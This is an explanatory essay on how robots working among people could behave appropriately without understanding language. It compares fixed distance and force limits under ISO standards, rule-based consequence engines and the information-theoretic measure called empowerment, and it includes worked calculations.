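# How robots can act appropriately around people without understanding language

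## Why a robot among people needs more than its task

Robots that work among people include carts in hospital corridors, arms on shared assembly lines and, more recently, humanoids on trial in private homes. Each has a task, such as fetching a part or putting away laundry. When fences or locked cells kept people out of a robot's reach, engineers had to specify little beyond the task. Without those barriers, a robot meets situations its task does not cover, such as when someone is coming the other way, has left something in its path or could use help. People handle these situations through foresight, custom and talk. Some researchers study how much of this a robot could manage without understanding language or custom, by calculating what it and the people near it can physically do.

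Computer scientists Salge and Polani (2017) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Most robotics research studies how a machine can reach a goal that someone has set. Salge and Polani were more interested in what the machine should do in the first place, and they set three requirements for any general guidance for robots.

The guidance has to supply new goals in situations nobody planned for, where the robot has no preset response. It also has to settle choices that the task leaves open. Several actions often lead to the same result, so the robot needs another reason to prefer one of them. Salge and Polani call this "breaking action equivalence". Finally, the guidance has to improve on the stop button. The usual safety measure is to cut power to every motor, but this is crude and can do harm if the robot is performing a vital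 function, such as steadying someone on a staircase, or if only movement would prevent the damage.

Salge and Polani treat safety, obedience and durability as secondary to whatever job the robot has, so their guidance runs in the background while the robot works. They did not offer this guidance as a complete ethics for machines.

### A hallway

In this invented example, a home robot has been instructed to put the clean laundry in the bedroom. It is carrying the basket down a narrow hallway, and the resident is walking towards it. A vase stands on the floor in the robot's path. The bedroom door at the far end is closed, and a visitor is inside. The robot has to decide whether to give way, what to do about the vase and whether to open the door.

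The instruction covers none of this. The robot could back up, press itself against the wall, or carry on and leave the resident to step aside, and the laundry would reach the bedroom in every case. It could steer around the vase, push it along with a foot, or lift it and set it down somewhere else. At the door it could go in, knock, wait, or leave the basket outside, though leaving it outside may not count as finishing the job. Stopping also has consequences, since a motionless robot with a laundry basket blocks a narrow hallway.

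Real machines are getting close to such scenes. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* describes a humanoid at a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026 that stopped hanging laundry to collect a package at the door, then went back to the laundry. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports a claim by Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, that its robots completed 56% of their household-chore trials in 30 homes that were new to them. Figure counted a trial as a success when the robot finished the whole chore, so the score doesn't measure whether the robot got in anyone's way.

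The hallway example also illustrates some basic terms. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment in whatever detail matters, such as where the robot, the resident and the vase are and whether the door is open. The robot never has direct access to the state, only to its sensor readings. An *action* is something an agent can do in one short step, such as rolling forward half a metre or closing a gripper. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. It can be as simple as "stop whenever something is closer than a metre" or as complex as a large neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The resident also has a policy in this sense, but the robot can only guess what it is.

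A *forward model* is the robot's prediction of what will follow from its own action or a person's. Salge and Polani write it as p(sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ), the probability of each possible sensor reading at the next moment, given the present reading and the action the robot takes now. It needs only to relate the robot's next few moves to what the robot will sense afterwards, not to model the whole house. That is enough to predict that a basket swung to the left will hit the vase. The resident makes the prediction harder, because where the robot ends up depends partly on which way she steps.

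A *convention* is a shared way of acting that people follow because others do, when another way would have worked as well. Keeping to the right in a corridor is a convention, because keeping to the left would work equally well if everybody did it. A robot therefore can't work out the correct side from a forward model of walls and wheels, but it could learn the local habit by watching people, or somebody could tell it. Knocking on a closed door is also partly a convention, though the visitor's wish not to have a robot walk in on her presumably is not.

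### Asimov's Three Laws and the case against using them

The obvious alternative is to write down how a robot should behave. The most famous attempt is the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his robots in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

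Asimov's laws were primarily a literary device, as Clarke points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, so it is not surprising that they fail as engineering. Their ambiguities and inconsistencies gave Asimov the conflicts for many of his stories. He thought the content of the laws unremarkable because he believed the same principles govern the design of any tool, which should be safe, do what its user wants and not fall apart. Salge and Polani accept those aims but object to putting them into a robot as sentences.

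One objection is that people do not agree on what "harm" covers, and lawyers argue over it case by case. Even the fairly simple sentences of the amendments to the US constitution have been debated for decades. A robot with a perfect command of English would face the same disagreement. Salge and Polani add that somebody or something has to work out which facts are relevant to a rule at a given moment. This is especially difficult for the First Law, because it bans harm through inaction, which makes every preventable accident nearby potentially relevant.

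Another objection is that a robot usually perceives the world very differently from a person, so it is not obvious how human words relate to what the robot perceives. Suppose the laundry robot navigates with a laser scanner at ankle height. It detects the vase as a small arc of distance readings, much like a table leg, and nothing in the data corresponds to "fragile" or "a present from her sister". Given such differences, Salge and Polani doubted that robots and people could have a common language at all.

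The Second Law requires still more, since a robot that must obey any order must first understand it. Salge and Polani note that even people do not understand every order they give one another. The ranking of the laws also creates a problem. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that can either scratch one person slightly or allow the destruction of every peaceful robot on earth. On a strict reading, the First Law forbids the scratch whatever the loss, but they suspect that most people would prefer the scratch if the loss were great enough.

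The argument from ambiguity proves less than it may seem to, because people run hospitals and nurseries using words as vague as "harm" and mostly manage. Vague words do need a competent interpreter, and no robot had one in 2017. The argument from the senses was stronger at that time, but it is also more vulnerable to later progress, since a machine that learns to connect images with words has at least part of what Salge and Polani thought was missing.

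Salge said in a Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, that the laws are made of language and "language has a high degree of ambiguity", so he and Polani were looking for something a machine could compute.

### What robots do with words in 2026

In 2017 Salge and Polani wrote that robots of the day could not turn a directive such as "do no harm" into behaviour. That claim needs some updating, because engineers now build vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is now reasonable to tell a robot to "put the laundry in the bedroom". Google DeepMind says that one of its 2025 models follows natural-language instructions on a humanoid and copes with objects it has not seen before. The company released a successor, Gemini Robotics 2, in July 2026, and The Star's *Google unveils Gemini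 AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) reports that it lets humanoids coordinate their whole bodies while reasoning through a task.

In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) suspected that many tests overstate how well robot models follow instructions, because the scene often allows only one sensible task and the robot can succeed while barely using the instruction. They built scenes in which several tasks were possible and only the instruction settled which one to do. They trained nine models on these scenes, then tested them on altered versions. In one set, which depended on phrases like "to the left of", a leading model called π0.5 aimed at the right target 99.1% of the time in the familiar layout. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction, its score fell to 45.5%. The score of an older version, π0, fell from 98.2% to zero. The instructions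 did affect π0.5, which scored far worse on average when the instruction was empty, but much of what looked like comprehension was memory of where objects had been.

A second result is more directly relevant to the hallway. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate instructions about *what* to do from instructions about *how* to do it, such as which path to take or where to grip. They reran episodes in which simulated robot arms had failed, adding a sentence of advice specific to the failure. As a control, they reran the same episodes with the advice reversed. For three general-purpose models combined, 12.8% of the failed episodes succeeded with good advice and 11.8% with reversed advice. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models in the study. Retrying with no advice succeeded more often, at 28.2%, but those retries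 also had a fresh random seed that the advised runs lacked, so the comparison between good and reversed advice is better controlled.

Park and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which pairs a whole sequence of movements with one sentence naming the task. When they trained models on descriptions of each segment, the arms moved in the advised direction in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%, which is close to chance. But the arms did not reliably succeed more often, and the improvement did not carry over to harder instructions.

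This matters because action equivalence concerns how a robot does its task. Every way past the resident completes the laundry task, so an instruction that picks out the considerate one ("keep close to the wall and let her go first") is of the type these models handle worst. The experiments involved robot arms moving objects with no people in the way, so they are only indirect evidence about hallways. Current models also fall short of obedience in Asimov's sense, since a robot under the Second Law would have to notice when an order conflicts with the First. According to a review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), they cannot reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands.

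The broad claim made in 2017 no longer holds, but a robot that accepts spoken orders may still lack a reliable way to turn words about manners into movement.

### Three families of guidance

Proposals for filling the gap fall into three families. The oldest uses fixed rules, in which people decide in advance what a robot must not do. Safety standards for industrial robots, for example, set limits on distance and force. Asimov's laws are also fixed rules, but they contain no numerical limits.

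Salge and Polani propose a *structural heuristic*, a rule for choosing actions based on which states they lead to, without using what words or customs mean. Theirs relies on *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. A structural heuristic applies the same formula everywhere, but the recommended action depends on the room, the people in it and the robot's own body. A fixed rule instead tests a quantity that its designers chose beforehand.

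The third family takes its norms from human language. A model trained on a great deal of text has learned from many remarks about vases and closed doors. Its designers can also give it a robot constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. A language model then checks the robot's proposed actions against this list, as in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

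In the hallway, the three families would have the robot attend to different things. A fixed rule might have it measure its distance to the resident. A structural heuristic would have it work out what she could still do depending on where it stood. A language model would draw on what people have written about meeting someone in a corridor.

People use words to design all of these systems, so "without language" refers only to what the robot must understand while it acts. In Salge and Polani's simulations, for example, a safety shutdown disables the robot whenever it comes within a set distance of a person. The shutdown exists because a moving robot close to a person may hurt them. The robot only compares its distance from the person with the limit, and switches off if the distance is smaller. It doesn't need to understand what "hurt" means, because the designers took that into account when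 they chose the limit.

The same holds for a structural heuristic. Its designers argue at length in English about why it should lead to decent behaviour, then give the robot a formula. With either method, the robot still has to recognise things. Even to apply the shutdown rule, it must distinguish a person in the hallway from a coat stand. To compute anything about the person's options, it also needs some model of how she moves and what she can perceive.

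## Fixed limits on distance, force and action

A fixed rule for a robot starts as a requirement in words, such as "a moving arm must not hit anyone". Engineers then look for a quantity that a sensor can measure and a threshold that will keep the robot within the requirement. A controller compares the measurement with the threshold many times a second and slows or stops the robot when the measurement crosses it.

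The measured quantity is never exactly what people care about. For example, people care about their distance from a robot arm only because it might hit them. Engineers have two main ways of turning this concern into a numerical limit. One keeps a moving robot from touching anyone, and the other allows contact but limits its force.

### Keeping a distance

The first method is *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot may keep moving only while its distance from the nearest person is at least the *protective separation distance*. Engineers choose this distance so that even if the person walks straight at the robot, it will have stopped before they meet. They get it by adding up everything that could close the gap in the meantime, and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, lists the parts:

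- how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes
- how far the robot moves before its brakes take effect
- how far the robot moves while braking
- an allowance for intrusion, meaning how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it
- allowances for error in the measured positions of the person and the robot

If the robot doesn't measure how fast the person is moving, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces that figure to ISO 13855, a machine-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) makes the common simplifying assumption that the robot keeps its full speed while reacting and then slows at a constant rate.

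Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person walks 0.64 m. The arm moves 0.10 m before it starts to brake. If it slows evenly, it averages 0.5 m/s while braking and moves another 0.15 m. The robot therefore needs a gap of at least 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m, before any allowances. Most of that distance comes from the person's walking, so a robot that moves slowly but takes a long time to stop still needs a lot of room.

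While the robot works, the controller can do the same calculation in reverse, using the current distance to find the highest speed from which the robot could still stop in time. With the brakes in this example, the arm could move at no more than about 0.5 m/s when a person is half a metre away. At 16 cm, the arm would already have to be stationary, because the person could cover that distance before it reacted.

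Published distances vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* gives about 0.8 m for a small arm running at half speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives only 0.236 m for a larger arm, but leaves out the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. The second figure looks optimistic because it combines a top speed of 5 m/s with a stop that takes 0.1 seconds and only 5 cm. An arm braking evenly from that speed in that time would travel 25 cm. The formula gives an accurate distance only if engineers enter accurate stopping times and distances.

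According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories typically apply the method by surrounding the workspace with a light curtain, which is much simpler than a running calculation. The curtain is a sheet of beams that stops the robot when something crosses it. Newer systems track the person's body continuously, calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach in the next moment, and stop the robot only if it could not otherwise avoid a collision. These systems allow a robot to keep working while someone is about 20 cm away.

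### Limiting the force of a contact

A robot that hands someone a cup has to come closer than any separation distance allows. For such cases engineers use *power and force limiting*, which lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the contact is mild enough. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes how the limit depends on the robot's mass and shape and on a table of maximum permissible forces and pressures.

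The calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. If a spring of stiffness k is pushing back with force F, it has stored energy equal to F²/2k. The greatest permissible force for a hand or a shoulder therefore implies a greatest permissible energy. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) then turns that energy into a maximum speed, using the effective masses of the robot and the body part. (The effective mass is the mass that actually takes part in the collision, which for a hand is much less than the whole person.) If μ is the two masses multiplied together and divided by their sum, the energy available in the collision is ½μv², and the highest permissible speed is

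v = F / √(μk)

Suppose the permissible force is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, the robot's effective mass is 4 kg and the body part's is 1 kg. These are round numbers for illustration and don't come from any standard. Then μ is 0.8 kg and the speed limit is 0.75 m/s. If the body part weighed 40 kg, with everything else unchanged, the limit would fall to about 0.35 m/s, because a heavier body part is less easily knocked aside and absorbs more of the blow.

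Both methods therefore limit the robot's speed, which a controller can change directly. However, the contact method needs more assumptions. Engineers have to decide in advance which part of the body the robot might hit and whether the person can recoil, because an impact does more harm to a hand trapped against a table than to one that can move away.

### What the standards cover

ISO (2016) published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 as a supplement to ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. The specification was the main reference for both methods for nearly a decade. In February 2025, ISO (2025) revised the second part of ISO 10218 and moved most of the specification's requirements into the standard. Anyone who claims to meet the new standard must follow its annex on separation distance, but the annex on contact limits is guidance.

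ISO still lists the specification as published but due for revision. Work on a successor began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. The successor will cover biomechanical thresholds, or how much physical contact different parts of the body can take.

ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new standard because only a complete application can be collaborative. The same arm poses different hazards depending on what it carries. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, two loads that the force table alone would not distinguish.

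These limits don't apply to the laundry robot in the hallway, because ISO 10218 is written for industrial workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household products and service robots in places open to the public. The difference also affects the numbers, since a child can run down a hallway much faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s.

Another standard, ISO 13482, is meant for robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", and ISO has been working on a broader edition for service robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft was sent for approval in July 2025, but by June 2026 the new edition had still not been published.

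Many humanoids must keep their motors running to stay upright, so cutting the power could drop the robot on the person the stop was meant to protect. Salge and Polani's complaint that a stop button can itself do harm applies here. ISO is drafting a standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, but it was still at the committee stage in June 2026 and covers only industrial settings. National law may not fill the gap. A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq in 2026 argued that the United States has no coherent framework for humanoids in homes, and that its existing rules were written with Roombas and robot arms in mind.

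### China's proposed ethics standard

The Chinese government wants to regulate the ethics of humanoid robots as well as physical contact. On 2 December 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the ministry asked for comments by 9 December on whether to start drafting the standards. Each would then take up to 18 months to draft. The main drafters of the ethics standard include Peking University and the robot makers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot.

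Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper that also relies on Xinhua, lists the standard's main provisions. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on. Users could turn off its emotional mode with one touch and would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. The standard would limit how much emotional companionship robots could offer and ban designs that foster emotional dependence. It would also require encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within set time limits, automatic privacy safeguards in private settings and a tamper-proof identifier for each robot.

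Some of these provisions would be easy to turn into conditions that a machine can check. A robot can verify that its identifying light or sound is on, and it needs only a clock to track a deletion deadline. An inspector can test the button for the emotional mode in a minute.

The rule on intimate contact is harder. Software could refuse to make certain movements without a recorded confirmation, but the drafters would first have to say which movements count. A robot that helps a patient wash has to touch her in ways that would be intimate in other settings. The privacy safeguards raise a similar problem, although it might be enough for someone to mark the bathroom and bedrooms on the robot's map.

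No sensor measures emotional dependence. The drafters could use a substitute, such as hours of conversation per day, but someone who chats with a robot all afternoon may be less dependent on it than someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it. A limit on hours would be easy to enforce but might have little to do with the harm. Distance is also an indirect measure of the risk of injury, but engineers can calculate how distance relates to a collision, and nobody has a comparable formula relating hours of conversation to emotional dependence.

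### Choosing among permitted actions

A large advantage of fixed limits is that other people can check them where a good measurement exists. An inspector can time how long a robot takes to stop or measure how hard it presses against a gauge. If the robot fails, the manufacturer knows what to fix. Fixed limits support certification more readily than the other approaches to guiding a robot around people.

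But the limits give little guidance on what a robot should do once it is within them. Suppose the laundry robot detects the resident and stops. A stationary robot satisfies the separation rule however close she comes, so it could block the hallway all afternoon. The limits would also allow it to back up at a low enough speed, or to creep forward until she retreated. The designers could add a rule that a robot blocking a corridor must reverse to the last wide spot. That would help in this hallway, but it would work badly if somebody were standing behind the robot, so they would need another rule for that.

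A more ambitious kind of rule ranks outcomes and leaves the robot to find an action that leads to the best one. Winfield, Blum and Liu tried this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) with a *consequence engine*. The engine uses a forward model of the robot and anyone nearby to simulate how each action the robot could take next would affect them all, then scores the results.

Their basic example involves a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the robot turns left or stands still, it stays safe but the person falls in. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it veers right, it bumps into the person before she reaches the hole, for a score of 4 each. The selection rule has two branches:

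- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself.
- Otherwise, it picks the action with the least bad outcome for the person.

The second branch applies here, so the robot veers right and bumps into her. A rule against contact would have forbidden the only action that helps. Winfield and colleagues compared their rule to Asimov's ban on letting a human come to harm through inaction, but did not claim it made the robot ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept.

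The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One carried the consequence engine and another stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square on the floor of an arena. Every half-second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each over the next 10 seconds. For these trials, they replaced the simple scores with weighted pulls, one towards the robot's goal and a stronger one towards anyone in danger.

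With one robot standing in for a person, the rescuing robot succeeded in every run. It left its route, got in the stand-in's way, and then continued to its goal. The conditions were very favourable. An external tracking system supplied both robots' positions, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the rescuing robot's model. The stand-in also steered away from obstacles automatically, so the rescuing robot could save it just by getting close. A real person might step around the robot and carry on towards the hole.

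The researchers then added a second stand-in, with both heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, a post on his blog, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Stand-ins saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save at least one stand-in, but Winfield explains that it dithered. It would start towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn around, and reach both too late. The engine recalculated every half-second, and the rule gave no priority to finishing a rescue already under way. Most of the successes depended on chance differences in position and timing that led the robot to detect one stand-in's danger first.

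Winfield had considered programming a rule for this dilemma but decided against it, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is reasonable for the question of whom to save, but much of the failure came from the robot not sticking to a choice. A coin toss followed by a ban on changing course would probably have saved one stand-in in most of those 14 runs, without anyone having to decide whose life matters more. The designers would still have had to foresee the problem, which hadn't appeared in runs with only one stand-in.

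Later work applied the idea to a humanoid robot. In Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), a separate "Ethical Layer" checks predicted outcomes against set rules. In four experiments, it enabled the robot to keep a second humanoid, again standing in for a person, from harm. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, concludes that the consequence engine specified what the robot should not do rather than what it should do. This is partly right, since the engine steps in only when it predicts one of the dangers on its list and otherwise leaves the robot to its task. But it seems a little unfair, because the engine also sent a robot across an arena to intercept someone.

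Like fixed limits, explicit rankings can be checked, though not as fully. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a small computer model, a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events in such a model, to prove that a person in danger never fell in if the robot had a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

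One of the two simulated people never fell into the hole and the other sometimes did, although nobody had ranked one above the other. The robot always moved first to the same corner, because it was the square nearest the goal that the robot could safely reach. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person. Dennis and colleagues note that a random choice among equally good squares would have changed the outcome. A rule for reaching the goal quickly, which its designers had not written as an ethical rule, determined who was at risk.

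The scores have a similar weakness. The engine could compare safety, a collision and a fall because people had listed those outcomes and scored each one. Somebody would have to do the same for the laundry robot, with outcomes such as a broken vase, a startled visitor and a resident who has to wait. The robot would give no weight to any outcome they forgot.

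## Empowerment, a measure of what an agent can bring about

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent could bring about from its current state, and how reliably. Unlike the consequence engine, it doesn't require anyone to score those outcomes as good or bad. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 as a guide for animals or robots that have no particular task.

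*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, explains the idea using a corkscrew as an example. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how owning one would affect their lives. They would also rather be healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. All these preferences are for being prepared, which helps with so many purposes that an agent could reasonably aim for it directly. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would work equally well for money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the sugar around a bacterium. They found one in information theory, which applies to anything with probabilities.

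### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a draw from eight equally likely cards has 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. For outcomes that are not equally likely, the general formula is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Information theorists call this quantity *entropy*. It is zero when the outcome is certain.

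*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If A is an agent's action and S is what its sensors register afterwards, then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term is the uncertainty about the sensor reading that remains for someone who knows the action. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons with equal probability, and each button turns on its own lamp. Someone who doesn't know which button the robot pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamps, and someone who does know has none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamps came on at random, knowing the button would not reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information would be zero.

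It would also be zero if the robot always pressed the left button, because everyone would already know which lamp would light. Yet the robot could have lit the other one. To measure what the robot *could* do, one has to find the mix of actions that makes the mutual information as large as possible. That maximum is the *channel capacity*:

C = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a)

Claude Shannon defined channel capacity in 1948 as the highest rate at which a sender can reliably transmit information over a noisy channel. To define empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's surroundings as the channel, its actions as the message sent, and its later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment counts only causal influence, so a robot that raises the blinds at sunrise every day is not treated as controlling the sun, even though the two events coincide.

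### The definition, with some examples

An agent's empowerment in state r is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what it senses after the last of them:

E(r) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | r)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, where n is the *horizon*, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

If each action has only one possible result, the formula simplifies to log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. On open ground it can reach 13 cells within two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. At the closed end of a one-cell-wide corridor it can reach only 3 cells, which gives 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. The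 values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, equivalent to 11 and about 46 reachable cells, and were highest in places with good access to the rest of the maze.

Noise lowers empowerment even when it leaves the number of outcomes unchanged. Suppose an agent can choose left or right, but 10% of the time it ends up on the other side. There are still two outcomes, but empowerment is only 0.53 bits instead of 1. The loss is much more than a tenth because the agent cannot know in advance which attempts will go wrong. If the result were reversed half the time, empowerment would be zero. If it were reversed every time, empowerment would be 1 bit again, because the agent could reach either side by choosing the opposite one.

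### How a robot computes it

A robot that maximises its own empowerment usually repeats four steps:

1. It uses its forward model to predict the state that each available action would lead to.
2. From each of those successor states, it predicts the results of every sequence of n further actions.
3. It computes the channel capacity from those sequences to their results, which is the successor state's empowerment.
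4. It takes the action whose successor state has the highest empowerment, or the highest average if the action could lead to several states.

An agent in the dead end would therefore walk out. One cell further along it could reach four cells instead of three.

When results are uncertain, the third step needs the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which dates from 1972. It begins by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence a, it then calculates how much the results of a stand out from the results of the whole mix:

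d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

It multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities so they add up to one, and starts again. It stops when the capacity estimate hardly changes.

On the open grid, two steps with five possible actions make 25 sequences, but these lead to only 13 cells. Five sequences end where the agent began, and only one ends two cells north. If the agent picks among the 25 at random, the mutual information is 3.54 bits. The algorithm raises the probability of the sequence that ends two cells north and lowers that of the five that return to the start. One round makes every cell equally likely and brings the mutual information to its maximum of 3.70 bits, though noisy problems usually take many rounds.

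The main obstacle is the number of action sequences. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes, each extra step of horizon multiplies that number by the number of available actions. With five actions, ten steps make almost 10 million sequences, and the robot has to evaluate them for every successor state. To reduce the number, Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2011 keeping only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building longer ones from those.

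### Having options and using them

The agent uses the mix of actions that achieves the maximum only to score a state, and doesn't carry it out. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent might move close enough to a cliff to jump off, because that gives it one more option. It would not jump, because an injury or a long climb back would leave it with fewer options. This depends on a forward model that predicts the fall correctly. If the agent's footing is unreliable, it also stays a little back from the edge, because it might fall by accident.

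*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between being in control and exerting control. A hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there is in control, because they can take any of the trails down. A hiker who sets off down a different trail each time is exerting control. The paper measures the control an agent exerts with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between actions and later states under the policies actually followed. In the grid example, an agent that chooses its steps at random has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits. An agent that always walks north has an effective empowerment of zero, although its empowerment is still 3.70 bits.

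Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as a conservative estimate. It is also much easier to work with, and some systems for assisting people use related measures. Learning algorithms can raise effective empowerment by training a simulated robot in skills that lead to recognisably different results, even when the robot sees only camera images. But a robot trained this way learns to use its options, which could include knocking over a vase, while the argument about the cliff concerns a robot that only keeps its options open.

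### Approximations for real robots

Real robots move continuously, not from cell to cell. A perfectly precise robot would have infinite empowerment, because it could store any amount of information in the decimal places of its position. Noise in real motors and sensors keeps the value finite. When the agent's world has no noise, programmers add a little. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to the safe training of mobile agents, argues that the amount added does not affect which states score highest.

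A harder problem is that nobody has a general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel. The crudest solution is to divide space into bins, but the divisions create false differences between positions. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line and rounds its position to the nearest whole number. It can reach two bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

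*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses sampling instead of bins. The program simulates each of a representative set of action sequences many times and estimates how distinguishable their results are. It can also learn the forward model from experience, using a statistical method called Gaussian process regression. The calculations were too slow to run while a robot was moving.

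A faster method assumes that, close to the current state, a small change in an action shifts the result proportionally and the noise follows a bell curve. The channel then splits into independent directions, each with a gain σᵢ that describes how strongly the actions affect it. Its capacity is

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢPᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the power that the agent puts into direction i, and the total must stay below a limit P. Without this limit, an agent could overcome any noise by acting more forcefully. A standard procedure called water-filling gives power to the direction with the highest gain until adding power to another direction would be more useful. The method is quick, but it blurs sudden changes, such as when a robot touches a box and can begin to push it.

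Neural networks can also be used to approximate empowerment. In the variational approach, one network proposes actions and another predicts which action caused a given result. The more accurate the predictions, the more information the results carry about the actions, which gives a lower limit on empowerment. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) presented an early fast approximation for continuous worlds. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) extended the variational approach to continuous actions and to environments with initially unknown dynamics.

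*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds empowerment to *model predictive control*, a method many robots already use. In this method, a robot simulates many possible action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again. Chung and colleagues scored each sequence partly or wholly by empowerment. They dropped a simulated one-legged hopper on the ground without instructing it to get up. It recovered into a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight, and stayed there. An older empowerment controller failed at this.

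The method needs many simulations running in parallel, more than a good task-specific score would require. Chung and colleagues don't report computing times or hardware, so it isn't clear whether a robot could run the method on its onboard computer. Ji and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, knew of no method that maximises empowerment, rather than effective empowerment, at scale in complex continuous settings. Their own experiments used small grids. A household robot would have to compute a much rougher approximation of empowerment.

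### What robot empowerment produces on its own

*Robot empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the robot's actions to its own sensors. The standard demonstration is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot that is too weak to lift it in one go. A controller that maximises empowerment swings the pendulum back and forth until it is upright and then balances it there, although nobody programmed that position as a goal. Empowerment is higher at the top because a small push there can send the pendulum either way, while at the bottom the motor can only rock it. Maximising empowerment also balances a double pendulum and keeps a simulated bicycle from falling over.

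Chung and colleagues tested whether this also helps with a task. They rewarded a controller only while a pendulum was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. With that reward alone, the controller never balanced a pendulum upright, because it almost never came across the reward by chance. With one of their search methods, empowerment alone kept a pole on a moving cart upright 81% of the time after the initial swing, and adding the reward raised that to 100%. For a double pendulum, the figures were 0% and 86%. But two of the four search methods never balanced the double pendulum, with or without the reward.

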